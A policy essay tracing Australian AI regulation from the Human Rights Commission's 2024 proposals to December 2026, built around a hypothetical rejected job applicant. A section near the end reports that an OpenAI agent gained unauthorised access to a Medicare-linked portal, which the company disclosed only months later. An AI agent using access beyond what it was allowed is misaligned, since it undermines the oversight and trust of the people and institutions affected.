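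Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group, was much more specific in its evidence to the Senate committee. It wanted a regulator that could gather information, impose fines, ban systems that fail safety standards, and order companies to retrain faulty ones. An office with those powers might find it harder to give advice, because companies may hesitate to describe their problems to a regulator that can fine them. Other regulators manage to both advise and enforce, but the Commission needed to say which powers it wanted.

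### A rejected job applicant

A hypothetical case shows what the new law would add. Mei applies for a job as an accounts manager. Her CV has an eighteen-month gap from when she was being treated for cancer. The employer's screening software, bought from a developer, marks down long gaps and rejects her within minutes.

Mei may already have a claim. The Disability Discrimination Act covers past illness, and a rule that disadvantages people who have been ill can be unlawful unless the employer shows that it is reasonable. She could complain to the Commission and, if conciliation failed, go to court. But she doesn't know that the rule exists, or even that software rejected her. The Commission warned that opaque systems could impose an "unattainable burden of proof" on people in her position. This overstates the problem a little, because the Fair Work Act generally requires an employer accused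 of rejecting someone for a disability to prove that it had a different reason. But that helps more with deliberate discrimination than with a neutral-looking rule about gaps, and Mei would still need some grounds for bringing a claim.

The Privacy Act lets her ask for the personal information the employer holds about her, unless the employer is one of the many small businesses the Act exempts. The employer can refuse to reveal its evaluation of her if the evaluation came from a commercially sensitive decision-making process. The disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 will not require the employer to tell her why she missed out.

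The guardrails would apply well before Mei sent her CV. The developer would have to look for bias in its data, test the software, warn employers about its limits and certify that it complied. For example, it could run thousands of pairs of CVs through the software, each pair identical except for a long gap in one. That would be hard to do with a human recruiter, and Professor Anton van den Hengel told the Senate committee that bias in machines is easier to measure and correct than bias in people. Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society were less optimistic about correcting it, because even the largest technology companies struggle to do so.

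The employer would then have to consider the risks in its own hiring, train someone to oversee the software, and tell Mei that AI had informed the decision. She could complain, explain the gap, and have a person look at her application again. Under the Commission's changes, hiring would be on the list, so the employer could not argue that the guardrails didn't apply. It would also have to explain the result in terms she could understand and justify the software's effect on her right to equality.

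None of this would compensate Mei. The guardrails require only an internal complaints process, and the department said liability and penalties would depend on the legal route chosen. She would still need discrimination law for a remedy, but she would know what to complain about, and a court could order the companies to produce test records that might not otherwise exist. If testing led the developer to fix the software before selling it, the bigger benefit would probably go to people who never complain.

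### Would existing law be enough?

Several industry and professional groups told the Senate committee that existing law already covered much of the problem. The Digital Industry Group, which represents technology companies, urged the government to clarify and strengthen existing laws before passing new ones. The Actuaries Institute wanted regulators to issue guidance, which they could do fairly quickly. Santow, who had led the work behind the original AI Commissioner proposal, also wanted existing regulators to be given the tools to apply current law to AI.

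The department had already replied in its proposals paper that most existing laws bind the companies that use AI rather than those that develop it, and take effect after someone has been harmed. A few sectors, notably medical devices, have checks before sale, but guidance cannot give other regulators powers that their statutes do not contain.

Mei's case suggests that the objectors are partly right. Parliament could help her with two narrower reforms: the right to request meaningful information that the Senate committee supported, and a rule requiring employers to prove that their software did not discriminate. Both might arrive sooner than an AI Act, but neither would make the developer test its software before selling it or do much for applicants who never ask questions. The best argument for an AI Act is therefore that it could prevent harm, particularly by regulating developers. The claim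 that people like Mei have no legal protection is much weaker.

A new office might also duplicate the work of existing ones. Mei's employer could have to answer to the Commission about discrimination, the privacy regulator about her data, and the AI Commissioner about the guardrails. To limit this, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggested letting a sector's own law take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the AI Act's standards. A company selling AI-based medical devices might then deal only with the medicines regulator. The department borrowed the idea from a Canadian bill, which lapsed in January 2025.

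This works well for checks before sale. No regulator currently approves hiring software, so an AI Commissioner who approved it would duplicate very little. Complaints are less straightforward, because Mei's could be both a discrimination matter for the Commission and a breach of the guardrails. The Commission did not say which office would act first, estimate what a new office would cost, or explain why creating one would be better than giving an existing regulator more powers, an option the department had left open. Its best answer to the charge of duplication was that the AI Commissioner would help existing regulators do their jobs.

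### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The Commission's 2024 submissions do not discuss catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Their closest reference is a UN resolution, quoted in the May submission, that lists accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors" among many other harms. Finlay had called AI an "existential threat" in 2023, but she meant a threat to truth and human rights.

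The department did consider these risks. It gave weaponisation as an example of catastrophic harm, and described concern that people could lose control of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, if the agents depart from the limits set for them. It said the likelihood and severity of these risks were unclear because there was little research. It also described the agents of 2024 as limited or at an early stage, which is no longer true. Under its proposals, developers of general-purpose models would have to test them for dangerous capabilities by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They would also have to tell the government when they trained large, state-of-the-art models that might develop such capabilities.

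The department asked whether the guardrails were sufficient for general-purpose AI, and the Commission did not answer. It indirectly supported the guardrails by supporting an AI Act, but its own proposals all began with a particular use of AI, such as hiring or policing, and the people affected. That approach can miss a model that is dangerous regardless of its intended use. Under human rights law, the right to life obliges governments to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, and the Commission could have used that duty to argue for testing powerful models before release.

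## The government's retreat from mandatory guardrails and her response

In December 2024, three months after the industry department proposed the guardrails, Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission how data and digital technology could make the economy more productive. The commission, which is separate from the Human Rights Commission, advises the federal government on economic and social policy. Within a year the government had abandoned the guardrails and adopted the Productivity Commission's recommended approach to AI law.

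### The Productivity Commission's advice

In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over ten years and raise labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 4.3%. It advised the government to pause the guardrails and pass AI-specific laws only as "a last resort", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The Commission argued that badly designed rules could discourage investment without improving outcomes, so the government should first check existing laws for gaps, according to Startup Daily.

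The productivity gain works out at about 0.4% a year, which is an estimate of what AI could contribute, not of what the guardrails would cost. The modelling appendix to the Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), has sections on AI's productivity effects, better use of data and lighter privacy compliance, but none on the guardrails. The figures suggest that a law that badly slowed the spread of AI would be expensive, but they don't show that the guardrails would have slowed it that much.

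The Productivity Commission wanted reviewers to ask how much risk each use of AI adds to the status quo. They would then ask whether existing law covers that risk, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement, and if not, how to amend it. A reviewer assessing the software that rejected Mei in the earlier example would compare it with human recruiters, then consider clearer guidance on disability discrimination, then an amendment to the Disability Discrimination Act. This could well lead to useful reforms. But if human recruiters already marked down people with gaps in their CVs, the software might seem to add no risk, even though Mei's right to equality is at stake either way.

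The Productivity Commission supported some regulation. It recommended a new duty in the Privacy Act to handle personal information in a "fair and reasonable" manner, taking account of necessity, proportionality and transparency. Human rights lawyers apply much the same tests to limits on rights. The Commission disagreed with Finlay mainly over whether AI needed its own law.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, took a position in between. In its submission, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it agreed that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort and opposed a comprehensive AI Act, but it also opposed pausing the guardrails. These views are compatible because Parliament could have put the guardrails into existing statutes.

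### Finlay's argument from trust

The interim report was expected to inform discussion at Chalmers' Economic Reform Roundtable later that month, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. On 18 August, Finlay (2025) made her own economic case in *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business*, an opinion piece for the public-sector news site The Mandarin. She argued that enforceable protection for people's rights would build trust in AI. People would then be more willing to use it, businesses could invest with confidence, and productivity would rise.

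Finlay called the guardrails "targeted and proportionate" and restated the Commission's support for an AI Act, with bans on unacceptable uses and a requirement for human oversight. She did not mention an AI Commissioner. She accepted that new laws should complement existing ones, but said the need to look for gaps "must not become an excuse for inaction". She denied that the United States was leaving AI unregulated, citing new laws in Texas and Colorado, though Colorado's had not yet taken effect.

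Finlay cited three corporate failures as evidence that neglecting rights destroys trust. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 24 hours because it was producing offensive content, Google's photo software mislabelled people of colour, and Amazon dropped its biased recruitment tool. These cases suggest that careless products can damage companies, but they are weaker evidence for a statute, since Microsoft and Amazon withdrew their products without one. Only Amazon's tool was clearly the kind of high-risk AI that the guardrails were meant for. The hospital algorithm in the Commission's 2023 submission would have supported her case better. Patients could not see that it had underestimated their needs, so a public backlash was unlikely to force a correction.

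There is some support for the idea that trust increases adoption. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* lists low trust among the barriers to adopting AI, along with poor skills, inadequate IT, cost and regulatory uncertainty. A new law might reduce distrust but add to the uncertainty until companies understood it. According to the Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report*, Australians' support for AI depends on visible safeguards, but that finding came from a discussion among invited participants, not a survey of the public. The Commission itself observed in 2023 that people keep using services they distrust. Distrust may matter more for sensitive uses, since someone who asks a chatbot for recipes might still refuse to show it her medical records.

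Finlay and the Productivity Commission agreed that adopting AI could raise productivity, though the Commission called the size of the gain considerably uncertain. They disagreed about whether the guardrails would speed up adoption or slow it down. Employers' adoption of screening software, for example, would rise only if certification reassured more hesitant employers than compliance costs deterred. Finlay did not estimate how many employers would fall into each group, and the Productivity Commission's estimate of AI's benefits does not include those figures.

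The economic case for rights would fail if Australians would adopt AI just as quickly without safeguards, but a person whom software had wrongly rejected for a job would still have the same complaint.

### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan and confirmed that it would not introduce the guardrails. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal". The law firm MinterEllison noted in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act either.

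The government's stated reason was that Australia already had "robust" legal and regulatory frameworks to build on, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. It also wanted to make the country more attractive to AI investors. Regulators would remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with help from a new AI Safety Institute in the industry department. Goldenfein and colleagues put the institute's cost at A$30 million. It would test AI systems, share information about risks and advise regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter.

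This did not close the gap in the regulation of developers that the department had identified in 2024. The institute might find a dangerous fault in a model, but the regulator it advised might have no power over the developer. The institute was also slow to start. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the institute was still recruiting staff and the government had scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts. By July, according to the Australian Government, the institute had begun testing frontier systems, the most advanced models.

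The government also ruled out the guardrails before it had finished looking for gaps in the law. In its final report, dated eight days after the plan, the Productivity Commission still urged ministers to complete and publish the reviews under way and to start any that had not begun. The Commission listed the guardrails among the measures to consider only as a last resort, but without those reviews nobody could know whether existing law would be enough, so Finlay's worry about an excuse for inaction was reasonable.

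### The Office of AI and the Australian Standards for AI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took a more interventionist line at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. Albanese, in *AI in Australia's interests*, announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027, and a new Office of AI in his own department. Despite the broad name, his most definite commitments concerned data centres. Operators of large new ones would have to:

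- underwrite new power supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

Albanese also promised that the law would let writers, artists and journalists control whether companies train AI on their work. The mechanism was still unsettled, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). State and territory leaders endorsed the data-centre plan on 26 August, after the federal government stopped insisting that the centres' power come only from renewables. Their communiqué also referred to conditions on AI training, but Mansour, Webb and colleagues could not tell what that meant in *Nine governments, one rulebook* (2026).

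The speech contained no rules for AI that makes decisions about people. Albanese said the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", which might cost Australia investment. He did not mention privacy or discrimination. Later that month, ministers dealt with some of these subjects in safety priorities that included the digital duty of care and the framework for automated decision-making. They also promised to examine consumer law on surveillance pricing, in which retailers use data about customers to set what they pay, and to discuss AI safety at work with employers and unions. In the same statement, the government made Finlay's economic argument, writing that "strong safeguards help build trust".

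The Office of AI differs greatly from the independent AI Commissioner that Finlay had wanted. Its job is to coordinate agencies, design the Standards and "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Because it works for the Prime Minister, it can press other departments to act, which an outside commissioner might find difficult. But working for the Prime Minister also makes it poorly placed to expose another Robodebt, and it has to attract AI developers while helping to write their rules. It has no stated role in enforcement, which Finlay had wanted the commissioner to have.

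### Finlay's reply to the Prime Minister

Finlay responded the next day in The Nightly and The West Australian. She called the framework "a welcome step" but said that it left out human rights and that they should be "a central and express part" of Australia's AI agenda. She was right about the omission, as Albanese had spoken of artists' control of their work and of rights that workers had won, but not of human rights.

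Finlay repeated her argument about trust, writing that the countries that succeed with AI "will not necessarily be those that move fastest". But she did not mention the guardrails or repeat her demands for an AI Act or an AI Commissioner. She may have thought it more useful to influence a bill that the government had promised than to ask again for one it had rejected. Her newspaper article was also short, so these omissions are weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

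The omission weakened her reply. A government could make human rights an "express" part of its agenda by adding a sentence to the introduction of a policy paper, which would give nobody a remedy. Finlay could have asked for a specific requirement in the proposed Standards, such as a duty on AI developers to assess, before training or release, how their models would affect people's rights.

The next official paper was no closer to what she wanted. In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026) invited comments on requirements for large data centres and conditions for AI training. Its headings cover energy, water, local communities, skills, security and the creative industries, but not human rights. The department said the Standards would complement separate work on privacy, consumer protection and the digital duty of care.

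### The Medicare breach and a new regulator

A security incident led the government to return to binding rules for AI developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only in September, in an email to a generic public inbox. Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable". The government ordered a rapid review.

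On 10 November, the day news of Finlay's departure appeared, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator that could impose heavy penalties. The regulator would enforce standards for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties for companies: securing their models throughout development and use, identifying and reducing major risks, reporting cybersecurity incidents, allowing independent assessments, publishing their safety frameworks, and adapting as the rules change.

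Several of these duties resemble the 2024 guardrails, and the regulator would have clearer powers over companies than the Commission specified for its AI Commissioner. But the reported duties omit the guardrails that would have helped people like Mei most directly. A company would not have to tell her that AI had influenced a decision about her, give her a way to challenge it, or make sure a person could step in. An employer that uses screening software would be covered only if it was also a frontier AI company.

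Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the review also suggested making it a criminal offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from engaging in harmful conduct. This would provide some of the clarity about liability that Finlay asked for in 2024, though a conviction would not necessarily compensate a victim.

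The government therefore changed course because an AI agent acted without authorisation, not because of biased hiring software or an unexplained welfare decision. The Commission had said almost nothing about loss of control in its 2024 submissions. Albanese nevertheless justified the change partly in terms close to Finlay's. He said that in countries without guardrails or standards, "social licence slipped", meaning that the public became less willing to accept AI.

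### The law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Australia still had no AI Act, and the Standards were not yet law. The technology commentator Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, described separate duties, each with its own timetable. He warned company boards against underestimating their combined effect because each measure looks narrow.

The nearest is the duty to disclose automated decision-making. According to Neely, the privacy regulator's guidance interprets this duty broadly, so an organisation cannot avoid it simply by having a person review the software's output.

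| Measure | Who would have to comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure of automated decisions** | Organisations covered by the Privacy Act | Starts on 10 December |
| **Further privacy reform** | Organisations covered by the Privacy Act | Draft bill released |
| **Digital duty of care** | AI companies and other digital services | Draft bill released |
| **Standards for data centres** | Operators of large data centres, with a proposed threshold of 30 megawatts | Bill due in early 2027 |
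| **Standards for frontier AI, with a safety regulator** | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Announced in November, for inclusion in the Standards bill |
| **Framework for automated government decisions** | Federal agencies | Attorney-General responsible for developing it |
| **Guardrails for all high-risk AI** | Developers and deployers across the economy | Abandoned in December 2025 |
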